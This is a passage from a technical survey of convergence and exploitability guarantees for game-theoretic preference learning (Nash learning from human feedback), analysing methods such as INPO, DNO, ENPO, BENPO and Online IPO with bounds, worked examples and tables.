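- **Symmetry:** if π̃ were identical to π̂, both games would give a win rate of exactly 1/2, and the prediction would have no error. The main part of the error is therefore at most L D √e, so it shrinks as the opponent gets closer to π̂. A smaller part is at most Le/2.
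- **Strong convexity:** the KL penalty makes the opponent's payoff curve downwards around its best reply, at least as sharply as a quadratic. Playing π̂ instead of π̃ would cost the opponent at least βD²/2. That cost is X, so D is at most √(2X/β).

Substituting the last inequality into the second gives X ≤ L√(2Xe/β) + Le/2, and therefore

X ≤ (2L²/β + L) e

For the logistic link, L is 1/4. With β = 0.1 and an error √e of 0.1, exploitability is at most 0.015. Reducing the error to 0.01 lowers the bound to 0.00015. Without strong convexity, D could be as large as 2, and the same steps would give only about 0.05 and 0.005. (The published version of this weaker bound is about half as large, because it takes the maximum distance to be 1.)

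A case with two responses shows where the square comes from. Suppose a beats b 51% of the time, but the estimate is 49%. Without a penalty, the policy switches completely from a to b, and its exploitability is 0.01. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the probability of a falls only from 52.5% to 47.5%, and the regularised exploitability is about 0.0005. Halving the error, with true and estimated win rates of 50.5% and 49.5%, would halve the exploitability without the penalty but cut the regularised exploitability to a quarter.

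Regret grows faster when exploitability is proportional to the estimation error than when it is proportional to the squared error. After t comparisons, the estimation error is typically proportional to 1/√t. In the first case, total exploitability over T rounds grows as the sum of 1/√t, which is close to 2√T, or about 2,000 after a million rounds. In the second, it grows as the sum of 1/t, which is close to ln T, or about 14 after a million rounds.

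The proof uses no special property of KL except strong convexity, so any strongly convex penalty gives the same kind of bound, including Shannon entropy and several measures of distance from the reference policy. The proof also allows for an inexact solver. If π̂ has regularised exploitability s in the fitted game, the same steps add at most 2s to the bound on X.

However, part of the improvement comes from an easier target. The fast rate applies to the regularised game with β fixed. To reach exploitability ε in the original game with N responses and a uniform reference policy, β has to be about ε/ln N. The factor 1/β in the bound then grows as ε shrinks, so the number of comparisons is again proportional to 1/ε².

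### Greedy Sampling and Explore-Then-Commit

Turning the squared-error bound into a regret bound requires data with information about every direction in feature space. Lee and colleagues assume that the learner has an exploration policy whose features have an average squared component of at least C_min in every direction. Because feature vectors have length at most 1, C_min can't exceed 1/d.

In their version of Greedy Sampling, one response in each comparison comes from the greedy equilibrium policy and the other from the exploration policy. The algorithm is therefore only half greedy, and its regret counts only the greedy half. With a KL penalty and the logistic link, the regret is at most a constant times the smaller of

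- d⁴ (log(T/d))² / (βκC_min)
- d² √T log(T/d) / √(κC_min)

Here κ, the smallest slope of μ over the possible range, is about 0.01 if preferences can reach 99 to 1. The factor d⁴ arises because Θ has about d² entries. One factor of d² comes from the uncertainty in the fitted matrix, and the other from the number of informative comparisons needed to reduce it.

The logarithmic bound becomes smaller than the √T bound only after about 10^12 comparisons when d = 100, β = 0.1 and coverage is the best possible, ignoring logarithms, κ and other constants. Under the same assumptions, the √T bound falls below the trivial bound of T after about 10^10 comparisons. Both numbers would be far larger for representations inside language models, which often have thousands of features.

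Explore-Then-Commit is simpler. Both responses come from the exploration policy for T₀ rounds. The learner then fits Θ with a penalty that favours matrices of low rank, solves the game once, and plays that policy for the remaining rounds. If Θ has rank 2r, the regret is at most a constant times

√(rT log d / β) / (κC_min²)

Longer exploration uses more rounds but reduces the squared error in every later round, and the best T₀ is proportional to √T. With only the weaker, unsquared error bound, the best balance would give regret of order T^(2/3). Lee and colleagues describe the result as free of polynomial factors in d apart from those in C_min, but 1/C_min² is at least d². The theorem also requires T to be at least of order dr/C_min⁴, or about 10^10 when d = 100 and r = 1.

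It is uncertain whether language-model data meet the coverage condition. Lee and colleagues suggest that developers can get diverse responses by sampling at several temperatures or from several models. That makes the condition more plausible, but C_min depends on the least-explored direction, and responses with different wording may not differ in every feature that affects judges. Iterative methods that compare only the current policy's samples can fail because they explore too little.

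The computational assumptions are milder than those of optimistic maximum likelihood, because fitting Θ is a convex problem for the logistic link and the learner never searches over a set of plausible functions. The learner still needs an exact equilibrium over all policies for each estimate, whereas the policies a neural network can represent form a non-convex family.

### Learning the final policy from noisy outcomes

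When the number of responses is small, the learner can estimate the table of win rates directly, without features or a penalty. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies how quickly play then approaches equilibrium when both players start out knowing nothing about the payoffs and see one noisy outcome per round. Hait, Li and colleagues credit the rates for players who can't see each other's actions to earlier work, including two papers by Fiegel and coauthors.

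| What each player sees | What converges | Best rate after t rounds | Rounds for a gap of 0.01, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | Average policy | t^(−1/2) | 10,000 |
| Outcome only | Final policy, in expectation | t^(−1/3) | 1 million |
| Outcome only | Final policy, with high probability | t^(−1/4) | 100 million |
| Outcome and both actions | Final policy, with high probability | t^(−1/2) | 10,000 |

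The final policy is harder to control because the learner has to explore and play well in the same round. An average can stay good despite occasional bad rounds, but a guarantee for the final policy has to hold whenever training stops. Preference learning belongs in the last row because the algorithm chooses both responses and always observes which ones the judge compared.

The problem is still hard when the learner knows both responses. Suppose y₁ always beats y₂, y₁ ties with y₃, and y₂ beats y₃ by a tiny margin. Always giving y₁ is an equilibrium, but always giving y₃ is not, and only comparing y₃ with y₂ can reveal this. A learner that discards y₂ because it loses so badly to y₁ would never find out that y₂ beats y₃. Hait and colleagues use this example to explain why methods that eliminate bad options fail in games, although they work when there is only one player.

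The algorithm divides training into periods, each twice as long as the last, so it updates the policy only about log₂ t times in t rounds. This suits human feedback because judges can work through large batches. At the start of each period, the algorithm estimates the payoffs from the previous period's outcomes and solves a game with an added penalty, the sum of log(1/π(y)) over all responses. The penalty grows without limit as any probability approaches zero, so every response keeps a positive probability. The algorithm reduces the penalty's weight over time.

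For N responses and t comparisons, the duality gap is at most a constant times N²/√t, up to logarithms. With 1,000 responses, guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 would take on the order of 10^14 comparisons. Hait and colleagues suspect that the factor N² is larger than necessary, since the best known lower bound grows only as √(N/t). In simulations of two security games, with payoff tables of 61 × 21 and 39 × 35, their algorithm had a smaller gap over 10 million rounds than five alternatives, only one of which used the opponent's actions.

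### Games over sampled responses

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (September 2026) keeps the table small by solving a separate game over N sampled responses for each prompt. Estimating the table is still much harder than solving the game. With 64 samples, the table has 2,016 pairs, and by the same Hoeffding calculation as before, estimating every entry to within 0.05 would take about 4.6 million human comparisons. The approach therefore depends on a preference model or an LLM judge that can predict win rates for responses it hasn't seen.

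The sample can also miss strong opponents. If the reference policy gives a certain kind of response 1% of the time, a set of 64 samples has a 53% chance of including none. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 298 samples and about 22 times as many pairs.

### Errors in the preference model

Collecting more data from the same source doesn't correct a consistent bias, such as an LLM judge's preference for long answers. The bound at the start of this section still applies, so a preference model within δ of the true win rate for every pair adds at most δ to the exploitability.

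The squared-error argument gives a second bound, which doesn't require the bilinear model. Suppose the model's predictions for the two orderings of each pair sum to 1. Its prediction error against an opponent at distance D is then at most δD, and D is at most √(2X/β), so

X ≤ 2δ²/β

With δ = 0.02 and β = 0.1, regularised exploitability is at most 0.008. With δ = 0.1, this formula gives 0.2, which is worse than the simple bound of 0.1. The penalty therefore improves the bound only when the model's error is below β/2. Both bounds use the largest error on any pair, while developers usually measure average accuracy on a test set. A model with good average accuracy can still be badly wrong about an unusual response that training then favours.

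A robust method accounts for the possible error when it chooses the policy. The pessimistic rule of Ye and colleagues chooses the policy with the best worst case over a set of preference functions, and it works with win rates as well as log-odds. Suppose a model predicts that b beats a 55% of the time, but the true figure could be anywhere from 45% to 65%. The equilibrium of the fitted game always gives b, which guarantees a win rate of only 45%. The robust policy gives b 75% of the time and a 25% of the time, which guarantees 46.25%. If the prediction of 55% is exactly right, the robust policy does slightly worse than always giving b, winning only 48.75% of comparisons with b.

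## Guarantees for methods that update the policy directly from comparisons

A developer can solve the game without first fitting a preference function. An exact mirror-descent step determines how much each response's probability should change relative to every other response's, so training can fit these relative changes directly to judged pairs.

The idea comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and coauthors introduced in 2023 for the standard pipeline. The exact solution of that pipeline, π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), implies that

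r(y) − r(y') = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β log(π(y')/π_ref(y'))

Subtracting the reward expressions for two responses cancels the sum over all responses, which is infeasible to compute. DPO puts this difference into the Bradley–Terry model and trains the policy to predict the annotators' choices, without a separate reward model. Game-based methods apply the same subtraction to a mirror-descent step, using a response's win rate against the current policy in place of its reward.

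### The INPO loss

INPO, the algorithm in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, approximates mirror descent on the KL-regularised game. For a single prompt, the exact step is

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(ηβ) πₜ(y)^(1−ηβ) exp(η P(y ≻ πₜ))

For any policy π and any two responses, let

hₜ(π, y, y') = log(π(y)/π(y')) − ηβ log(π_ref(y)/π_ref(y')) − (1 − ηβ) log(πₜ(y)/πₜ(y'))

This is the change in the pair's log-odds beyond what the pull towards the reference policy would produce by itself. Taking logarithms of the exact step gives

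hₜ(πₜ₊₁, y, y') = η [P(y ≻ πₜ) − P(y' ≻ πₜ)]

A developer could fit hₜ to the right-hand side by regression, but would first have to estimate both win rates, each from many comparisons. INPO needs only one comparison per pair. It draws two responses from πₜ, asks a judge which is better, and minimises the average of

[hₜ(π, y_w, y_l) − η/2]²

where y_w is the winner and y_l the loser. The target for hₜ(π, y, y') is therefore η/2 when y wins and −η/2 when it loses, which averages η[P(y ≻ y') − 1/2]. Since hₜ is always a difference g(y) − g(y'), the regression looks for one number per response whose differences best fit these targets. Setting the derivative with respect to g(y) to zero makes g(y), measured from its average, equal to the average target over all opponents y'. Those opponents come from πₜ, so the average is η[P(y ≻ πₜ) − 1/2], exactly as the mirror-descent step requires. The argument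 fails if the developer draws the pairs from some other policy.

In the two-to-one cycle, suppose the current policy gives y₁, y₂ and y₃ probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with η = 1 and no KL penalty. Judges prefer y₃ to y₂, so the average target for that pair is +0.167. But the exact step lowers the log-odds of y₃ against y₂ by 0.083, because y₂ wins 55% of its comparisons with the current policy and y₃ wins only 46.7%. The regression recovers this step because it must also fit the pairs that include y₁, the most common response, which y₂ beats. The data are noisy, because each individual target is 0.5 or −0.5, while the correct changes are all smaller than 0.1 in size.

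With unlimited comparisons, the exact mirror-descent step is the only minimiser of INPO's loss among policies that can give the same responses as the reference policy. The convergence theorem in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* assumes that every round reaches this minimiser. Let B be a limit on the size of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) during training, and let D be the largest divergence of any policy from π_ref. With a suitable step size, the duality gap of the mixture of all T policies is at most a constant times

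max(Bβ, 1) √(D/T)

B and D need not grow with the number of responses. Exact updates from the reference policy keep the log-ratios between −1/β and 1/β, so Bβ is at most 1. The strongest opponent in the regularised game also has a divergence of at most 1/β, since a larger penalty would exceed any possible gain. The regret argument then bounds the mixture's regularised exploitability by √(2/(βT)). At β = 0.01, about 80,000 exact updates reduce this bound to 0.05.

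INPO outputs its final policy instead of the mixture, and this last iterate also has a guarantee when updates are exact. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* that each exact update multiplies the divergence from the regularised equilibrium by at most 1 − ηβ, for step sizes up to 4β/(1 + 4β²). At the largest step size, this rate matches the one for magnetic mirror descent. The open question is what happens when the learner has a limited number of comparisons.

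### DNO and the error of one learned step

Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, analyse a learned step with limited data. Their method, DNO, approximates mirror descent on the original game, without a KL penalty. As in SPO, the reward rₜ(y) is the response's win rate against the current policy. For each pair, DNO computes a target and a prediction:

- z = σ(rₜ(y) − rₜ(y'))
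- ẑ = σ((1/η) [log(π(y)/πₜ(y)) − log(π(y')/πₜ(y'))])

DNO minimises the cross-entropy loss, −z log ẑ − (1 − z) log(1 − ẑ). This loss is smallest when ẑ = z, which means the log-odds of the pair have changed by η(rₜ(y) − rₜ(y')). Because win rates lie between 0 and 1, the targets z lie between 27% and 73%. The practical version of DNO replaces these targets with a record of which response ranked higher.

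DNO's targets contain the win rates explicitly, so the exact step minimises the loss whichever policies supply the pairs. A developer can therefore include responses from a stronger model, which INPO's derivation doesn't allow. But DNO needs an estimate of each response's win rate, while INPO needs only the winner of each pair.

Rosset and colleagues also show that each exact update beats the policy before it. The update maximises P(π ≻ πₜ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ), and the current policy itself scores 1/2 on this objective, so

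P(πₜ₊₁ ≻ πₜ) ≥ 1/2 + (1/η) KL(πₜ₊₁, πₜ)

This monotone improvement doesn't imply progress towards equilibrium. In the cyclic example above, the new policy beats the old one 50.1% of the time but is further from equilibrium. As the policies circle the equilibrium, each one beats its predecessor but loses to the policy from three-quarters of a cycle earlier.

Their Theorem 1 bounds the error of a single learned step. With N training pairs and a finite policy class Π, the average squared total variation distance between the learned policy and the exact step is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

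Cₜ R² log(|Π|/δ) / N

The class must contain the exact step, and R is an assumed limit on the log-probability ratios. The concentrability coefficient Cₜ measures coverage. Its numerator is the learned policy's average squared error in log-odds on pairs that the exact and learned policies would produce, and its denominator is the same error on the training pairs.

Sampling from the current policy keeps Cₜ small when steps are small. Win rates average 1/2 under πₜ and can't exceed 1, so an exact step multiplies a response's probability by at most e^(η/2), which is about 1.65 at η = 1. If the same limit holds for the learned policy, Cₜ is at most e^η, or about 2.7 at η = 1.

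The theorem covers one round and assumes the win rates in the targets are known, so it doesn't establish that DNO reaches equilibrium. Rosset and colleagues expect the errors to appear as an extra term in the guarantee that Swamy and colleagues proved for exact updates, but don't prove it. The regret proof behind that guarantee uses the divergence of a rival policy from the learner's policy, which depends on the logarithm of each response's probability. But total variation hardly changes when a very rare response becomes twice as likely, and a good response may need many such doublings before the policy gives it often.

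### When the current policy never samples the better response

Nan and colleagues turn this weakness into a negative result about INPO. They construct a game on which, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy INPO produces in rounds 0 to T has a duality gap above a fixed constant, as long as

4n(T + 1) ≤ δ e^(1/(4β))

where n is the number of comparisons per round.

The game has one prompt and three responses. Response a always beats b, b always beats c, and a ties with c. The reference policy gives a and c probability ε = e^(−1/(4β)) each and gives b the rest. The policy class contains the reference policy, the policies produced by many successive exact updates from it, and the regularised equilibrium.

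INPO starts by sampling pairs from the reference policy, and nearly all of them are (b, b). For such a pair, hₜ is always zero, so every policy in the class has the same loss. The proof breaks this tie by keeping the reference policy. This choice is natural because gradient descent would also leave the current policy unchanged when the gradient is zero. Each pair includes a or c with probability at most 4ε, so the probability of sampling either one in any of the T + 1 rounds is at most 4n(T + 1)ε.

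The table gives the number of comparisons for which the learner stays at the reference policy with probability at least 95%.

| β | e^(1/(4β)) | Total comparisons, n(T + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | none |
| 0.05 | 148 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 270,000 | 3,400 |
| 0.01 | 7 × 10^10 | 900 million |

The result is vacuous at β = 0.1, and the construction requires β to be below about 0.09. At β = 0.01, INPO could use hundreds of millions of comparisons without learning anything.

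The reference policy is also very bad in this game. A policy that always answers *a* beats it almost every time, so its exploitability in the original game is close to the maximum of 0.5. In the regularised game, always answering *a* still scores about 0.75 after a penalty of 1/4, so the reference policy's exploitability is about 0.25. The proof establishes a smaller duality gap of 2β KL(π_ref, π*_β), because it uses only the equilibrium policy π*_β as an opponent. This gap is about 0.09 at β = 0.01 and doesn't depend on the number of rounds, but it shrinks towards zero with β.

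The exponential appears because a weak penalty makes very rare responses worth finding. In a game with two responses where one always beats the other, the regularised equilibrium multiplies the better response's odds under the reference policy by e^(1/(2β)). The better response is therefore common at equilibrium if its reference probability is above roughly e^(−1/(2β)), which is 0.7% at β = 0.1 but 2 × 10^−22 at β = 0.01. A learner that samples only from its own policy needs on the order of 1/ε samples to see a response of probability ε. The same update would succeed if it had exact win rates for all responses. At β = 0.01 and η = 0.02, a would then become the most common response after about 3,500 rounds.

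The instance also rules out a guarantee that simply adds up one-step errors in total variation. The first exact step raises the probability of a by 1%, from 1.39 × 10^−11 to 1.40 × 10^−11, so a learner that stays at the reference policy makes an error of about 10^−13 in that step. Over 3,500 rounds these errors sum to less than 10^−9, yet the policy remains almost as exploitable as a policy can be. DNO would have the same problem if it started from this reference policy and sampled only from its own policy. Its theoretical version starts from a uniform policy, which avoids the problem with three responses, but a uniform policy over texts would produce random characters.

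### ENPO

Nan and colleagues propose Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), which adds two terms to the learning problem. One keeps the learned policy close to the previous one, and the other decides which responses to sample. In each round, ENPO

- collects pairs in which one response comes from an earlier policy and the other from a separate "explorer" policy;
- estimates the win rate against the current policy of every response in the pairs collected so far, by comparing it with fresh samples;
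- fits the next policy to the mirror-descent targets by squared error, with a bonus for giving high probability to the current policy's own recent samples;
- chooses a new explorer.

The bonus has the same form as the loss in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses. Here the examples are the learner's own outputs, so the bonus discourages large changes. An exploratory version of DPO by Xie and coauthors (2025) uses a similar term with the opposite sign, which lowers the probability of responses from the reference policy to encourage new ones. The analysis of that method relies on a reward function.

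To choose the explorer, ENPO searches the policy class for an alternative to its learned policy and for a policy to sample from. The search maximises how much the alternative differs from the learned policy on the sampled responses, relative to how much the two differ on the existing pairs. In the three-response game, the class already contains policies that often give response a, and the search favours such a policy, so ENPO can start sampling a after its first search.

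The proof splits a learned step's error on any rival policy's responses into the error on the learner's own samples and the difference between those samples and the rival's responses. The bonus controls the first part. The explorer controls the second, because it would have prioritized sampling the relevant responses if the difference were large.

The theorem assumes that the class is finite and that it contains the reference policy, the equilibrium policy and the exact mirror-descent update of every policy in it. The last condition may fail very close to equilibrium. The log-ratio between any two policies in the class must also be at most V/β for a constant V. With η = 2β/(1 + 4β²), the regret over T rounds is then, with high probability, at most

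((1 + 2e^(η(2V+1)))/η) (V/β + 20 √(SλT))

where λ = 16(1 + (V² + 1)/β²)L² and L is a logarithmic term. The coefficient S limits how often policies that agree on all earlier pairs can disagree on new ones. It is at most a constant times log T times a coverage coefficient, which is no more than 9 when there are three responses. Regret grows as √T, so the exploitability of the mixture falls as 1/√T, and the dependence on 1/β is polynomial instead of exponential.

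The constants are nevertheless enormous. With the three-response class, β = 0.01, 95% confidence and the best possible S, the bound falls below 0.25, the regularised exploitability of the reference policy, only after about 10^18 rounds. Round t uses on the order of t³ comparisons, so the total is over 10^71. Exploitability therefore falls only as the eighth root of the number of comparisons, and halving it takes 256 times as many. Nan and colleagues say they didn't try to minimise the batch sizes. With the current constants, ENPO's guarantee requires fewer comparisons than INPO's exponential threshold only when β is below roughly 0.001.

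ENPO doesn't fit a preference model or solve a game in each round, but it requires an exact search over policies, and over pairs of policies to choose the explorer. No efficient procedure for this is known for neural networks. DENPO, the version that Nan and colleagues train on language models, uses a simpler substitute for the search.

### BENPO

A second algorithm, Bonus-Explorer ENPO (BENPO), has a much smaller regret bound but does not update the policy directly from comparisons. It fits a preference function by maximum likelihood, solves the regularised game exactly and samples a response yₜ from the solution. It then compares yₜ with the response on which the plausible preference functions disagree most.

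This choice fits the squared-error bound for regularised games. Nan and colleagues show that the duality gap is at most 4/β times the average, over the policy's responses, of the squared prediction error against the worst opponent. BENPO collects data on exactly those opponents, so the errors can't stay large for long. For a finite class 𝒫 that contains the true preference function and has eluder coefficient d, the duality gaps over T rounds sum to at most a constant times

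d log(T|𝒫|/δ) / β

With d = 100, a million candidate functions, β = 0.01 and 95% confidence, this bound is about 330,000 after ten million comparisons, ignoring the constant, which gives an average gap of about 0.03. The greedy method's regret bound also grows only logarithmically in T, but its constant e^(9/β) is about 10^391 at the same β.

BENPO differs from the optimistic algorithm of Ye and colleagues mainly in its explorer, which chooses a single response for each prompt instead of a whole policy. For text, the explorer would have to search every possible response and, for each one, find the two preference functions that disagree most while fitting the data. BENPO needs few comparisons, but nobody knows how to do this computation exactly for a language model.

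### Finite, realisable classes and language models

A finite policy class can reasonably describe a neural network, because computers store its parameters with limited precision. A model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters has at most 2^(128 billion) possible settings. The theorems depend on the logarithm of this number, which is about 9 × 10^10. With Cₜ and R equal to 1, DNO's one-step bound would be uninformative until each round used on the order of 10^11 pairs. Training only ten million of the parameters would lower the logarithm to about 110 million. The number of pairs actually needed may be much smaller, since many settings produce nearly the same policy, but the theorems don't account for this overlap.

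The harder condition is that the class must contain the exact update of each of its policies. One natural family satisfies it. Suppose each response has a list of features φ(y), win rates have the form P(y ≻ y') = 1/2 + φ(y)ᵀΘφ(y'), and the policies are

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(θᵀφ(y))

A mirror-descent step then changes only the vector θ, so the updated policy has the same form. This family of policies is infinite. Rounding θ would make it finite, but most exact updates would then fall between the rounded values.

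A neural network has no such guarantee. Its new log-probabilities would have to equal a blend of the old ones and the reference policy's, plus a multiple of each response's win rate. A network may represent this approximately for one round, but over many rounds a network of the same size has to represent the combined effect of all the earlier win rates, and the approximation errors can accumulate. In the three-response game, Nan and colleagues satisfy the condition by listing the successive updates, which takes about 270,000 policies at β = 0.01.

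An artificial class matters less for a negative result than for a positive one. The instance shows that INPO can fail even when its assumptions hold, so those assumptions alone can't give it a good guarantee at small β. But it doesn't show that language models fail in this way. In the instance, the learner gets no information about a until it samples a. A language model's parameters affect many responses at once, so comparisons between common responses can also make a rare response more likely.

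Any particular 100-token answer is extremely rare, but judges may like thousands of variations equally well, so the probability of one exact text is also the wrong quantity to consider. The instance is relevant when a whole kind of good response is missing from the model's samples, such as a proof method the model almost never tries, and less relevant when the reference model already produces good answers a few times in every hundred. The experiments of Nan and colleagues probably belong to the second case, since INPO improved on its starting model with β = 0.0025, where e^(1/(4β)) is about 10^43.

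Even when the policy class contains every exact update, these results assume that training finds the policy with the lowest loss in each round, which gradient descent on a neural network doesn't guarantee.

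## Guarantees for parameterised policies trained by gradient descent

Gradient descent changes response probabilities only indirectly, through a network's weights. This undermines two parts of the tabular proofs, because the objective is not convex in the weights and the network may be unable to represent an equilibrium. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) prove in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that gradient descent can still reach the regularised equilibrium, but under conditions that language models don't meet.

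### Flat gradients and missing equilibria

Against a fixed opponent, a policy's win rate is linear in its probabilities, and the KL penalty is strongly convex in them. So if no small change to the probabilities improves the policy, it is already the best reply. *On The Global Convergence Of Online RLHF With Neural Parametrization* (Gaur, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) points out that many alignment methods are derived from this tabular structure, and that a neural parameterisation removes the strong convexity.

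The gradient of a softmax policy can shrink as the policy becomes more exploitable, as an example with two responses shows. A softmax policy stores one number θ per response and makes the probabilities proportional to exp(θ). Suppose response a always beats response b, β = 0.01, and training starts at the reference policy. If that policy gives each response probability 0.5, its exploitability in the regularised game is 0.24, and the gradient with respect to θ has length 0.18. If it gives a probability 0.001, the exploitability rises to 0.43, but the gradient is 250 times smaller, at 0.0007. This happens because a softmax gradient multiplies each response's advantage by its probability, so the θ of a rare response hardly changes. A mirror-descent step does not multiply by the probability, and it raises the log-odds of a by η/2 in both cases.

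The family of policies can also lack an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors with only deterministic policies, at least one player can always gain by switching. The minimax theorem doesn't apply because the family doesn't include mixtures of its policies. Allowing some randomness doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the family contains only three policies, each playing its favourite move 80% of the time and the other two 10% each. Counting ties as half a win, the paper-heavy policy beats the rock-heavy one 74.5% of the time. The scissors-heavy policy beats the paper-heavy one at the same rate, and the rock-heavy policy beats the scissors-heavy one, so there is still no equilibrium.

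Tiapkin and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the equilibrium and exploitability over all policies, including those the network can't represent. If the network can't get close to that equilibrium, their bounds include the gap as an error that further training doesn't remove.

### The self-play policy gradient and Online IPO

Their basic algorithm is ordinary gradient descent against a copy of the current policy. For an opponent μ, the loss is

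J(θ; μ) = P(μ ≻ π_θ) + β KL(π_θ, π_ref)

Each update sets μ to the current policy πₜ, holds it fixed, and takes one gradient descent step of size γ on θ.

To estimate the gradient, the learner samples two responses y and y' from its current policy and asks a judge to compare them. Let p be 1 if y wins and 0 if it loses, and let

A = 1/2 − p + β [log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π_θ(y')/π_ref(y'))]

The estimate is (A/2)(∇log π_θ(y) − ∇log π_θ(y')). If y wins and the policy hasn't yet moved from the reference, A is −1/2, so the step raises the log-probability of y relative to y'. The penalty term weakens this effect once the policy favours y more than the reference does. Because log-ratios can be very large, the learner clips A to [−M, M], which limits the noise but introduces a small bias.

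This algorithm is equivalent to Online IPO, which Calandriello and coauthors proposed in 2024 as an online version of identity preference optimisation (IPO). For each judged pair, Online IPO minimises

[log(π_θ(y)/π_θ(y')) − log(π_ref(y)/π_ref(y')) − (p − 1/2)/β]²

The quantity in brackets is A/β, so the gradient of the square is a constant times the estimate above. (Tiapkin and colleagues write the target as p/(2β), which matches only if wins and losses count as 1 and −1.) Calandriello and colleagues had already shown that the two methods have the same expected gradient and that Online IPO converges to the equilibrium, but they gave no rate. Tiapkin and colleagues show that the gradients also agree sample by sample, apart from scaling and clipping, so their rates also apply to Online IPO.

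The Online IPO loss is the INPO loss with ηβ = 1. INPO fully minimises this loss before sampling new responses, whereas Online IPO samples new responses after every gradient step. EGPO also has a policy-gradient form, but according to Tiapkin and colleagues it needs responses drawn uniformly from all possible texts, which is impractical for a language model.

### The assumptions

The convergence theorem has five conditions:

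- **Lipschitz parameterisation:** moving the weights by a distance d changes the policy's probabilities by at most Gd in total.
- **Smoothness:** moving the weights by a distance d changes the gradient of J by at most Ld.
- **Approximate Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality:** the squared length of the gradient, plus a constant ε_PL, is at least 2m times the exploitability. Apart from that constant, a policy can have a small gradient only if it is near equilibrium.
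- **Harmless corrections:** after each step the learner may adjust the weights, provided that the adjustment never increases exploitability.
- **Controlled gradient estimates:** the bias is at most ε_grad, and the variance of the noise is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons in a batch.

The PL inequality, which replaces convexity, allows a nonconvex objective but rules out suboptimal policies at which the gradient is zero. In the two-response example, m can't exceed about 6 × 10^−7 when the policy chooses response a with probability 0.001.

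For a softmax policy, the PL constant is β times the square of the smallest response probability, so it approaches zero if any probability does. The learner therefore corrects each policy after its gradient step. It raises any probability that has fallen below a fixed fraction of a baseline policy's, and subtracts the added amount from the response whose probability has grown most relative to the baseline. This can slightly lower the win rate, but at sufficiently low probabilities the reduction in the KL penalty outweighs that loss. With this lower limit, m stays above a positive constant and ε_PL is zero.

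For policies that depend on prompts, Tiapkin and colleagues use conditions on the Fisher information matrix. The score of a response is the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the weights, and the Fisher matrix is the average product of the score with its own transpose. The matrix's smallest eigenvalue, m_F, must be positive, so moving the weights in any direction changes the policy's probabilities. No score can be longer than M_g.

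A further condition, compatibility, requires that for each prompt, the change that would improve a tabular policy is close to a linear combination of the scores. The constant ε_bias bounds the squared approximation error, measured on the worst response and averaged over prompts. Under these conditions, G = M_g and m = βm_F²/(2M_g²).

### The moving best reply

Let Sₜ² be the exploitability of πₜ in the regularised game. It equals the current loss J(θₜ; πₜ) minus the lowest loss any policy could achieve against πₜ. The descent lemma compares this gap before and after one update.

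Smoothness ensures that a small gradient step reduces the loss against the old opponent. But the opponent then changes to πₜ₊₁, which changes both the learner's loss and the best achievable loss. Let νₜ₊₁ be the best reply to the new policy. The change in the opponent adds at most

1/2 × (total change in the policy) × (distance from πₜ₊₁ to νₜ₊₁)

to exploitability. If g is the gradient estimate, the Lipschitz condition limits the policy's change to Gγ‖g‖. As in the squared-error bound for learned preferences, the KL penalty limits the distance to the best reply to Sₜ₊₁√(2/β). The combined bound contains Sₜ₊₁ on both sides. Solving for it gives, when gradients are exact,

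Sₜ₊₁ ≤ √(Sₜ² − γ‖g‖² + (γ²/2)(L + G²/(4β))‖g‖²) + γG‖g‖/√(8β)

The final term would be absent if the opponent never changed. For very small steps, exploitability falls if ‖g‖ is greater than GSₜ/√(2β). The PL inequality guarantees only that ‖g‖ is at least Sₜ√(2m), so the argument works only if βm > G²/4. Tiapkin and colleagues assume βm ≥ G², which leaves enough margin for larger steps. With exact gradients and γ = 1/(2L), each update then multiplies exploitability by at most 1 − m/(4L), down to a floor of 3ε_PL/(2m).

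They leave open whether the method really needs this condition. For tabular softmax policies, a calculation near the equilibrium suggests that it doesn't. Let δ be the error in θ, F the Fisher matrix at equilibrium and K the table of margins above 1/2. Under very small exact steps, δ changes at the rate

−βFδ + FKFδ

Since K is skew-symmetric, the second term rotates δ without changing its length, while the first term shortens it for every positive β. The updates therefore converge from nearby starting points if the steps are small enough, even when βm is far below G². The proof requires exploitability to fall at every update, which is a stronger condition than convergence. This calculation doesn't cover distant starting points or neural networks, and Tiapkin and colleagues observed unstable progress at small β.

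The error from gradient noise is normally proportional to γ², where γ is the step size, while progress is proportional to γ, so smaller steps are enough to remove the effect of noise. Here, the moving opponent adds a noise term proportional to γ to the descent lemma. With a fixed batch size, the bound on exploitability therefore levels off at a multiple of G²/(βm²) times the noise variance, however small the steps become. To avoid this, the theorem uses batches of about t/m comparisons at update t.

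This extra noise, which Tiapkin and colleagues call intrinsic, may come from the proof. For softmax policies, regularised exploitability is a fixed, smooth function of θ, even though the opponent moves. Unbiased noise should therefore cancel on average to first order in γ, leaving an effect proportional to γ². The lemma loses this cancellation because it bounds the size of each change before averaging. A tighter proof might allow a fixed batch size with shrinking step sizes.

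### Rates

In the stochastic theorem, step sizes are about 4/(mt) and, with high probability, the exploitability of the final policy falls roughly as 1/t, down to a floor set by ε_PL and the gradient bias. Batches grow in proportion to t, so the total number of comparisons grows as the square of the number of updates. The table gives the rates for a target exploitability ε, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

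| | One prompt, tabular softmax | Many prompts, Fisher conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | 1/ε | 1/ε² |
| Comparisons | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁴ |
| Clipping level M | log(1/ε) | 1/√ε |
| Approximation floor | None | Proportional to ε_bias/β |

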